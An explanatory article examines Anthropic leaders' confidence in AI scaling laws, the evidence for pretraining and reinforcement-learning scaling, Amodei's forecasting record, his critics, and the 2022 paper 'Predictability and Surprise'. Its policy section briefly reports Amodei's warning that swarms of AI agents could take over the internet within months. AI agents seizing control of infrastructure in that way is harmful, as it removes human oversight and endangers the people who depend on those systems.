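# Anthropic leaders' confidence in scaling and the paper "Predictability and Surprise"

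## Scaling laws and the "big blob of compute" hypothesis

Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei is its chief executive, and Kaplan is a theoretical physicist by training. They worked together at OpenAI on influential early measurements of how language models improve with scale, and have argued since then that the improvement will continue. Their confidence draws on two things that are easily confused: a set of measured curves, known as scaling laws, and a broader conviction about what makes AI systems improve, which Amodei calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis.

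A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text before it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights inside it) to raise the probability assigned to the token that actually came next.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over text it was not trained on. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

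Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, often mathematics or programming problems with answers that a computer can check, and the algorithm makes behavior that led to a reward more likely. Researchers usually measure progress in RL by the success rate on tasks rather than by loss.

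### The measured curves

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Amodei was a co-author and guided the project. When neither data nor model size held training back, the loss followed a power law in compute:

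L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute, spent on a model of the best size for the budget, and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). The constant depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no fundamental meaning. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to 2.67 and, after another factor of ten, to 2.38, while its perplexity would fall from 20 to 14.5 and then to about 11. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but regularly, so a team can estimate the loss of a large run from a series of small ones.

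The relation between compute and loss held across eight orders of magnitude. The evidence on data was thinner, covering a little over two. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends leveling off at the top of their range, but they knew this had to happen eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero.

They also found that two of their scaling laws eventually contradict each other. They estimated that compute-efficient training needs data to grow only as about the 0.26 power of compute. Their law for data implies that, with data growing this slowly, the loss can fall no faster than compute to the power −0.03, but their law for compute has it falling as compute to the power −0.05. At large enough scale, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws meet near 10,000 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), at a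 trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and they must break down there or earlier. The team called these values highly uncertain, by about a factor of ten in either direction. They also conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the entropy of language, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor.

In 2020 that point was far away. By 2022 DeepMind had spent two-thirds of that compute on a single model, and its researchers had revised the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of more than 400 models to an equation with a floor:

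L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by using a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite training. The match between the 1.69 and the earlier 1.7 is probably partly luck, because the two teams used different text and different tokenizers.

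With the floor included, the total loss falls much more slowly than the 2020 law predicted. For Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test its results, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor. Ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, lowers the loss to about 1.86. That is 0.96 times the original loss, compared with 0.89 under the 2020 law, but the part above the floor shrinks by nearly 30%. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor might be the better measure, since a small decrease in it could mean a large gain in quality.

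The other revision concerned how to divide additional compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule on which adjustments to a model's parameters shrink during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Chinchilla then scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same compute.

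The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and developers now train small models far past it because such models are cheap to run.

The first scaling law had the general shape right but not the training recipe. The 2020 team had tried various learning-rate schedules and found that they made little difference to models trained to convergence, but it had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their own line of best loss for each level of compute bends slightly, so projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. No accepted theory predicts when such a bend should appear. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power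 law as unclear. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei called scaling "almost entirely an empirical fact". He tentatively suggested that language has a few common patterns and a long tail of subtler ones, and that each tenfold increase in scale captures more of the tail. He added that this does not explain why the curve is so smooth.

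### The 2017 hypothesis

Amodei's conviction predates these measurements. His first job in AI was in Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, building the best speech-recognition system he could. He had plenty of data and processors, and he tried simple changes. He told Patel that he added layers to the network, trained it for longer, added new data, and saw very consistent patterns. At first he assumed the patterns were specific to speech. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same thing in other areas, including the video game Dota and robotics, where he thought others had mistaken a shortage of data for a failure of scaling.

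He wrote the idea down in an internal-style memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. In February 2026 he restated it to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and said that he still held it. Clever techniques, on this view, matter little. He recalled a list of seven things that do matter:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
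3. the quality of the data, which must also cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, meaning measures that keep the calculations numerically stable as the system grows.

He did not separate the last two. The first four also depend on one another, because the compute used in a pretraining run is roughly the product of model size and tokens processed.

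A scaling law is a numerical curve for one kind of model, one measure and one range, so researchers can test it by training the next model and checking whether the result falls on the curve. The "big blob of compute" hypothesis is a non-numerical claim about which causes matter, and it is meant to cover robotics and game-playing as much as text. The 2020 curves are evidence for the hypothesis, as Amodei says, but they could hold for text prediction even if the hypothesis failed elsewhere.

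Amodei describes the hypothesis as basically the same as *The Bitter Lesson*, a slightly later essay by Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, and the two are close. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run. His examples are chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In each field, researchers built their own understanding into their systems, which brought short-term gains followed by a plateau. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

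But Sutton was giving advice about research strategy, on the grounds that computation keeps getting cheaper. He names search and learning as the methods that scale, and lists no conditions on data or numerical stability. His advice is compatible with doubting that language models are the right thing to scale, as he apparently does. As Patel paraphrased the objection, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

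Amodei partly agreed. Models train on trillions of tokens, far more words than a person ever encounters, so they do learn less efficiently. He called this a puzzle that probably does not matter. He suggested that pretraining sits somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a person's brain starts with a great deal of structure while a model starts with random weights. The analogy leaves Sutton's question open, but it does show that needing a lot of data doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which is about what works rather than how efficiently it works.

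### Can the hypothesis fail?

The hypothesis rules out very little if one of its seven factors can always explain a failure. For example, if a laboratory used a hundred times more compute and its model got no better, a supporter could say that the data were too narrow, the objective was wrong, or the calculations had become unstable, and any of these might be true.

Patel raised a similar case with Amodei in 2023, asking what he would conclude if scaling stalled before human-level intelligence. Amodei listed a shortage of data, a shortage of compute and an unsuitable architecture. If it was none of those, he would suspect the training objective. Next-token prediction might give too much weight to common tokens and too little to the rare ones that determine whether a program works, and the remedy would be some form of RL. He said he would be very surprised by a wall that had nothing to do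 with architecture. Still, he would have responded to the stall itself by considering another item on his list.

The comparative part of the claim, that methods matter little next to scale, is easier to test, and some evidence strongly supports it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affected its performance. A network 6 layers deep and 4,288 units wide came within 3% of the loss of one 48 layers deep and 1,600 units wide.

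Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Amodei himself said in 2023 that older recurrent networks would scale with a different slope. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announces a new model, reports that nine months of work on architecture, optimization and data selection let the company match its previous model's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. That is a large gain from changes that are supposed to matter little. However, data selection is on Amodei's list of factors that do matter, and Meta does not report how much each change contributed.

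A weaker version of the hypothesis holds up reasonably well against this. In that version, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, but the curve keeps its general form. Even testing that would require someone to fix the recipe, publish a fitted curve and then train the larger model. The individual scaling laws make the predictions that could prove wrong. The hypothesis is credible because of those laws, so it matters whether RL has any.

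### Whether reinforcement learning scales the same way

Patel pressed Amodei on this point in the 2026 interview. Three years earlier, public trends had shown how loss improved over many orders of magnitude of compute, but for RL, Patel said, there was "no publicly known scaling law". Amodei replied that RL was "just the same". He said other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic saw this too, on a wide variety of tasks. He did not name the other companies or give figures.

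"Log-linear" means that each factor of ten in compute adds the same number of percentage points. This is a different shape from the power law for loss, and it cannot go on for ever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Patel was also slightly out of date. Four months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published a law for RL, and it had a ceiling:

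R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. When B is 2, about the value the team measured for its best recipe, ten times C_mid yields 99% of the possible gain. Increasing compute tenfold again adds less than 1% of the possible gain.

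The study used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Its longest run lasted 100,000 hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, so RL can be predictable. However, different recipes had different performance ceilings, and some that looked better early on ended up lower. In one comparison, raising only the numerical precision of the model's final layer increased the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

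Amodei could fairly cite that result as support, since numerical stability is on his list. But it is also awkward for him, because a laboratory using the lower-precision recipe would have seen its gains flatten and could have concluded that RL had stopped scaling, and more compute would not have helped. A larger model also raised the performance ceiling, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

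Work from 2026 helps reconcile the log-linear curve with the curve that has a ceiling. Meta reported log-linear gains during RL on its training problems and smooth gains on held-out problems, though it published no formula. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that a curve with a ceiling rises log-linearly over a short stretch before it bends. One can therefore infer almost nothing about where the ceiling is from a straight line over a modest range.

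The same study contains the best support for Amodei's view that pretraining and RL are parts of the same phenomenon. Its models, which had 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles with RL. Pretraining loss predicted the later puzzle score, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at high. Models that had pretrained on more games also improved faster under RL. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they trained on mathematics. These are small models in narrow domains, but lower pretraining loss did go with better results after RL. RL mostly helped the models get the answer at the first attempt. When the larger chess models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL barely raised the share they solved.

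Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two curves directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, where the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened, so the log-linear line increasingly overpredicted its scores. Forecasts were reliable on mathematics but much less so on coding and planning.

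The longest extrapolation uses a different measure. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) scored agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess, because their average reward was too uneven to predict. Elo rose log-linearly with compute, and forecasts held for up to a hundredfold increase in compute. However, Elo has no maximum, so it can keep rising at the same rate even when the success rate is close to its limit.

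Amodei's "just the same" is therefore too strong. RL gains are regular enough to forecast when the recipe is stable, and pretraining loss helps to forecast them. But the published tests on language models reach only about two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas the pretraining law rested on eight orders of magnitude. The ceiling on RL gains also depends on the recipe. Amodei also claims that RL will generalize as pretraining did once the practice tasks are varied enough, much as OpenAI's GPT-2 became more general than GPT-1 when its training text broadened. He may be right, and Anthropic may have the curves to show it. But when Cheng and colleagues added code to the training mixture, performance improved in coding and not in every other area.

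## How Amodei and Kaplan argue from scaling to forecasts

Scaling laws forecast a loss or a success rate, but Amodei and Kaplan use them to forecast something much larger, which Amodei calls "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" for short.

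His case for expecting it soon takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay. He wrote that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as compute and training tasks grow. Three years earlier they had struggled with elementary school arithmetic, and now they were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematics. He concluded that if the trend continues, "which is not certain", AI must surpass people at essentially everything within a few years.

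### The premises and the objections to them

With his interviews filling in the gaps, the argument has four premises:

1. Loss keeps falling as compute, data and training time grow.
2. Those inputs keep growing.
3. Lower loss, with more RL on top, brings broader ability.
4. Nothing that models still lack differs in kind from what they can already do.

The forecast depends on all four. If they were independent, someone 90% sure of the forecast would have to be about 97% sure of each.

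The usual objection to the first premise is that developers will run out of text. Amodei conceded to Patel in 2023 that, on a naive view, the field was not far from that point. He did not expect this to block progress, because there are many other sources of data and many ways to generate more, but he declined to give details, so his answer was more an assurance than an argument. It has held up so far. In February 2026 he said that pretraining was still producing gains.

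Cost is the main threat to the second premise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of scaling, expects the race for computing power to stall. He has compared the big data-center companies to airlines, which have high expenses, intense competition and thin margins (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*).

Amodei has described the financial risk more concretely than his critics have. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. But data centers take a year or two to build, so the company has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be. If it ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he told Patel, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. So he plans for hundreds of billions.

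Patel asked why someone who expected a country of geniuses would hold back. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but unsure how quickly customers would pay for it. The trillions in revenue might come one year after powerful AI arrives, or two, or conceivably five. The position is coherent, but it makes the second premise weaker than the first. Revenue pays for much of the next round of compute, so slow adoption would also slow the growth in capability, which Amodei treats as coming before adoption.

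Amodei's own doubt about the third premise concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. But he said models already apply much of what they learn from checkable tasks to these harder-to-check ones. Patel suspected that anyone who really believed this would not need to distinguish between the two kinds of task. Amodei said he was almost certain, and that in the bad case models would still carry over some of what they learned.

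The fourth premise has the least support. Amodei defended it in 2023 by pointing out that people had once drawn the boundary at reasoning or programming, and models had since crossed both. Patel's version of Sutton's objection, that people learn from far less data, puts the boundary elsewhere. His example was his own video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, but he could not coach it to improve as he would a person. He added that programming may be a special case because the existing code is a written record of the job.

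Amodei replied that a model can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that it learns from what it reads there. He said that this and broad training "may just be enough", though he did not know. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning on the job, within a year or two. The forecast would hold if continual learning proved unnecessary or was solved that soon, but neither outcome follows from a scaling law.

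### How Amodei's confidence changed

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognize the scaling hypothesis, in 2019 and 2020. In hindsight, he puts his 2019 confidence in it at about 50%. He told Patel in 2023 that he had thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, captured the essence of language, and that he had wondered whether to put the effort into RL instead of more pretraining. Pretraining then went further than he expected.

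By 2023 Amodei thought the scaling laws were very unlikely to simply stop, but he also said, "We could hit a wall tomorrow," and that if that happened, he would blame the training objective. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling laws are empirical regularities, not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, Amodei assumes powerful AI more than he argues for it, though the essay is often cited for its timeline. He wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, then set the question aside to discuss what would follow. He repeated the caveat in January 2026. A month later, he told Patel he remembered the essay as predicting 2026, "maybe 2027", and called that a hunch that could be off by a year or two.

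In the same conversation he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, and later at "99%, 95%". His hunch, at about even odds, was that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. He split the remaining 10% evenly between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the hard-to-check tasks. That gives no probability to the wall he still thought possible in 2023. A decade of steady progress justifies giving a wall less probability, but it's hard to see how it justifies giving it none.

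Dario Amodei has since sounded even more confident. He told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is more cautious. In The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, she says the company could be wrong to assume that the pace will last.

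### Kaplan's version

Kaplan made his case in a June 2025 talk at Y Combinator, the startup investor. He described progress in both the range of things a model can handle and the length of the tasks it can complete. For task length, he relied on the evaluation group METR, which had found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Kaplan thought the remaining work was mostly to give models better memory and knowledge of the organization they work in, and to find ways to train them on work that is hard to judge.

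When asked what would persuade him that the trend had broken, he said he would first suspect a mistake in the training, such as the wrong architecture, numerical precision that was too low, or a bottleneck nobody had noticed. He said such mistakes had been the reason whenever scaling had seemed to fail over the previous five years.

That advice is sensible for an engineer with a disappointing training run, and it rests on experience. But it is a weak test of the forecast, because someone who treats every early departure from the curve as a mistake in the run will be among the last to notice a real departure. Kaplan did not say how many failed fixes would change his mind.

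Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call it "misguided" to predict the capacities of future AI from METR's graph, as quoted in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. The graph covers particular kinds of task, so it can't show that AI will soon do everything. On those tasks, though, progress has been faster than extrapolation predicted. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached it in April, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of forecasts.

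### What is exponential?

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power", and that powerful AI would probably follow if they held for another year or two. The first claim is wrong as written. The scaling laws for pretraining relate compute to loss, and the relation is a power law with steeply diminishing returns.

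No published scaling law has ability growing exponentially with compute. If ability grew that way, every additional unit of compute would multiply it by the same factor. For example, if going from one unit to two doubled a model's ability, going from two to ten would multiply it by 2⁸, or 256.

The exponential appears when time replaces compute on the horizontal axis. Suppose that developers increase compute tenfold every two years. Putting that into the 2020 law gives

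L(t) = L(0) × 10^(−0.025t)

where t is in years. This is an exponential, but a slow and falling one: loss drops by about 6% a year and takes 12 years to halve. With a floor, only the part above the floor can shrink this way.

METR's time horizon does grow exponentially over time. If it doubles every seven months while compute rises tenfold every two years, it grows about 11 times longer for each tenfold increase in compute, which is again a power law. Not all of this growth is due to compute, because training methods also improved over the same period.

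Amodei often uses "exponential" to mean growth over time. He told Patel about one fast exponential in what models can do and a second, following it, in how quickly the economy adopts them. He described the first as progress from a smart high school student to a smart college student to someone starting professional work. Those steps aren't measured in any unit, so nobody can say whether capability is doubling. The growth over time also depends on exponential growth in the inputs, so the argument still relies on the second premise and involves its costs.

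Another objection does not undermine the essay, because it concerns whether AI speeds up its own development, and capability can grow exponentially without that. 林 (2026), in *AI指數級成長？*, summarizing a Mashable article, contrasted the essay with the system cards that Anthropic publishes alongside its models. In the card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and in the card for Claude Fable 5, it reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI itself. Both statements are also compatible with the modest estimate Amodei gave Patel in February, that coding models made Anthropic's overall progress 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier.

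### Marcus's criticism

The first of Marcus's two claims is that scaling would stop working. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and pointed to large models' failures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In September 2025 he wrote in the New York Times that Amodei and others had put far too much faith in an unproven hypothesis. In the passage that Mind Matters (2025) quotes, he describes scaling laws as hypotheses based on historical trends, not physical laws like gravity.

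Amodei had told Fridman much the same ten months earlier. The two men agree on what kind of evidence they have but disagree on how far to trust it. The record since 2022 clearly favors Amodei on that question. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics that followed. Todd recounts that Marcus called this prediction "pure fantasy". Todd adds that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

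Marcus's second claim is that data and compute are not enough. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he urges researchers to learn from how people reason, and he calls for world models, work on causality and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This claim is harder to dismiss than his first. Todd attributes recent progress to four drivers: pretraining, RL, more computation when answering, and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The first three are forms of scaling, but scaffolding is partly design. The success of all four shows that progress did not hit the wall Marcus expected, but we can't tell from it how much of that progress scale alone would have produced.

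### The forecasting record

Few of Amodei's forecasts have both a date and a clear test. These are the main ones:

| Made | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model is hard to tell from a well-educated person | About 2026 | Met, in Patel's judgment |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | No deadline | Open; models do prove unsolved theorems, one part of the definition |
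| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed for software in general |
| February 2026 | AI does software engineering from end to end | 2027 to 2028 | Open |
| February 2026 | Powerful AI, at about even odds | 2027 to 2029 | Open |
| February 2026 | Powerful AI, at 90% | 2036 | Open |

The forecast about code is the most disputed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier. It had been eleven months, and his dating moves the deadline from September 2025 to about the end of that year. He is right that 90% of lines is a weak test, and that critics misread him as meaning 90% of programmers' jobs. But the forecast was about code in general,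 so success at Anthropic, which makes the tool, does not show that it came true.

Todd finds this pattern among AI company leaders as a group. What they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Nearly everyone else expected slower progress than occurred, and their errors were larger. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize caliber until about 2054. Todd also underestimated progress, though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

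However, "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close for most of the rest.

If Todd's ratio applied to Amodei's hunch of one to two years, the range would become one to six years, and powerful AI might come as late as 2032. This is only a rough correction, because the ratio comes from much shorter forecasts. The corrected range would still be consistent with his ten-year forecast.

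Amodei's view of his own record has shifted. In February 2026 he told Patel that progress had gone "roughly" as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he had not foreseen the particular success in coding. In September he told CBS that he hadn't fully grasped what exponential growth would feel like once it arrived, according to The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026). The title of CBS's interview video has him saying, more bluntly, that he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress".

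The two remarks can both be true, since a person may predict progress correctly and still be shaken when it happens. But the first is a weaker claim than it seems, because an error of a year or two is small compared with a decade of progress but about as large as the whole interval in a forecast of one to three years.

### The commercial interest

Anthropic needs investors and customers to believe that its models will keep improving, and by mid-2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A forecast of powerful AI within a few years helps with both. The leaders' errors are also in the direction one would expect from self-interest, but sincere enthusiasm would produce the same pattern, and the forecasters in Todd's review who had no company to promote made larger errors.

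Amodei's policy proposals are harder to read as a sales pitch. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block dangerous ones, modeled on aviation safety. On September 12 he called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. In an interview CBS News published that weekend, he called the curve "a warning sign that we need to slow down".

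This was a change of position. In the summer of 2025 he had said he got very angry when people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he had still dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on.

A cynic could answer that warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and that strict rules can protect established companies from newcomers. Amodei has had to deny that he wants to control the industry. The slowdown he proposes would let Anthropic keep releasing models after more rigorous testing. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that his call came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same call, so Anthropic was not offering to fall behind alone.

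Even so, a law that lets officials block a release would be costly to a company that depends on releases. Amodei himself thinks that money distorts judgment in this industry, mainly by tempting its leaders to play down the risks. "This is the trap," he wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), arguing that AI is such an attractive prize that civilization struggles to impose any restraint. His plans for buying compute are probably better evidence of what he believes than either the forecasts or the warnings, because a mistake in those plans could ruin the company. They suggest that he expects very rapid progress but will not stake Anthropic's survival on the exact year.

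## The 2022 paper "Predictability and Surprise" and the dispute over sudden abilities

The forecasts of powerful AI assume that lower loss leads to broader ability, and Amodei and Kaplan had both coauthored a paper that warned about this assumption. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argued that developers can forecast a model's average performance but not its particular abilities. Amodei was one of the three people who wrote the text, and Kaplan helped conceive the project and built the infrastructure for its experiments.

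The paper attributes four features to large generative models:

1. General performance improves smoothly with scale.
2. Specific capabilities can appear abruptly.
3. Inputs are open-ended. People can ask about anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it.
4. Outputs are open-ended. Even for a fixed question, nobody can say exactly what the model will produce.

"General performance" covers two claims: that loss follows a power law, and that lower loss is associated with better results across many tasks. The team was less sure of the second. It wrote in one place that loss correlates "loosely" with performance, and in another that the two correlate well on average.

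### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Smooth general scaling is compatible with abrupt specific scaling because the average loss covers every kind of text, and a single task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 nats to zero, its average loss would fall by 0.000005 nats, too little to notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Amodei made the same comparison to Patel in 2023. He said the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while the arrival of arithmetic or coding is hard to predict and sometimes very abrupt.

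The paper gives three examples of abrupt scaling:

| Task and model family | Smaller models | Largest model | Gap in size below the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion | 13-fold |
| MMLU exam questions, Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion | About 40-fold |
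| Short computer programs, Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion | Twofold |

The gaps in the last column weaken the first two examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), covers eight model sizes, but none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. A steady gain of 19 percentage points per doubling would fit those two results as well as a sudden leap would. DeepMind trained no Gopher models between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. These results show that a large improvement happened somewhere in the gap and that someone extrapolating from the small models would have missed it, but they can't show how abrupt it was.

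The Gopher example also fits the weather comparison badly. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, so it should behave more like a season than a day, yet it roughly doubled. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, reports that the largest model beat the smaller ones in 55 of the 57 subjects, mostly by a wide margin. The exceptions were abstract algebra and high school mathematics. If the smooth loss curve hides many small jumps, those jumps are not all independent.

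Google's programming models have no such gap, but how predictable their improvement looks depends on the scoring. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had each model write 80 programs for every problem. (Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, not 138 billion.) The share of all programs that worked, which Ganguli and colleagues used, rose somewhat unpredictably. The share of problems with at least one working program rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, to about 60%.

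On a subset of 100 problems, the last doubling in model size multiplied the share of working programs by 2.6, from 8% to 21%, while the number of problems solved rose from 48 to 63. The number solved didn't grow perfectly regularly either, since the previous eightfold increase in size had added only 13 problems, but with 100 problems that could be chance. The same programs look like a jump on the first measure and roughly a trend on the second.

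### Abilities that nobody had looked for

The paper's own experiments are mostly about open-endedness. In one of them, Ganguli and colleagues had a language model predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, a task they believe nobody should give to a language model. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organization ProPublica had analyzed the same records to examine COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Each prompt contained 50 examples with known outcomes, followed by a description of a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. The team then compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

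The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It was also biased. A false positive here is a person whom the model expects to reoffend but who does not. COMPAS produced false positives 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the language model the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it included race. In absolute terms the model made fewer such errors than COMPAS, 30% for Black and 12.6% for white defendants against 45% and 24%. (Those two rates for the model give a ratio of 2.4, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

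Ganguli and colleagues caution strongly that the records contain errors and biases of their own, and that another measure of fairness showed no clear trend with model size. The result still supports their point that a general model can acquire a harmful skill that nobody intended, but not their point that abilities can appear abruptly. Accuracy rose with model size, and the bias grew smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, so anyone who had tested smaller models could have anticipated both.

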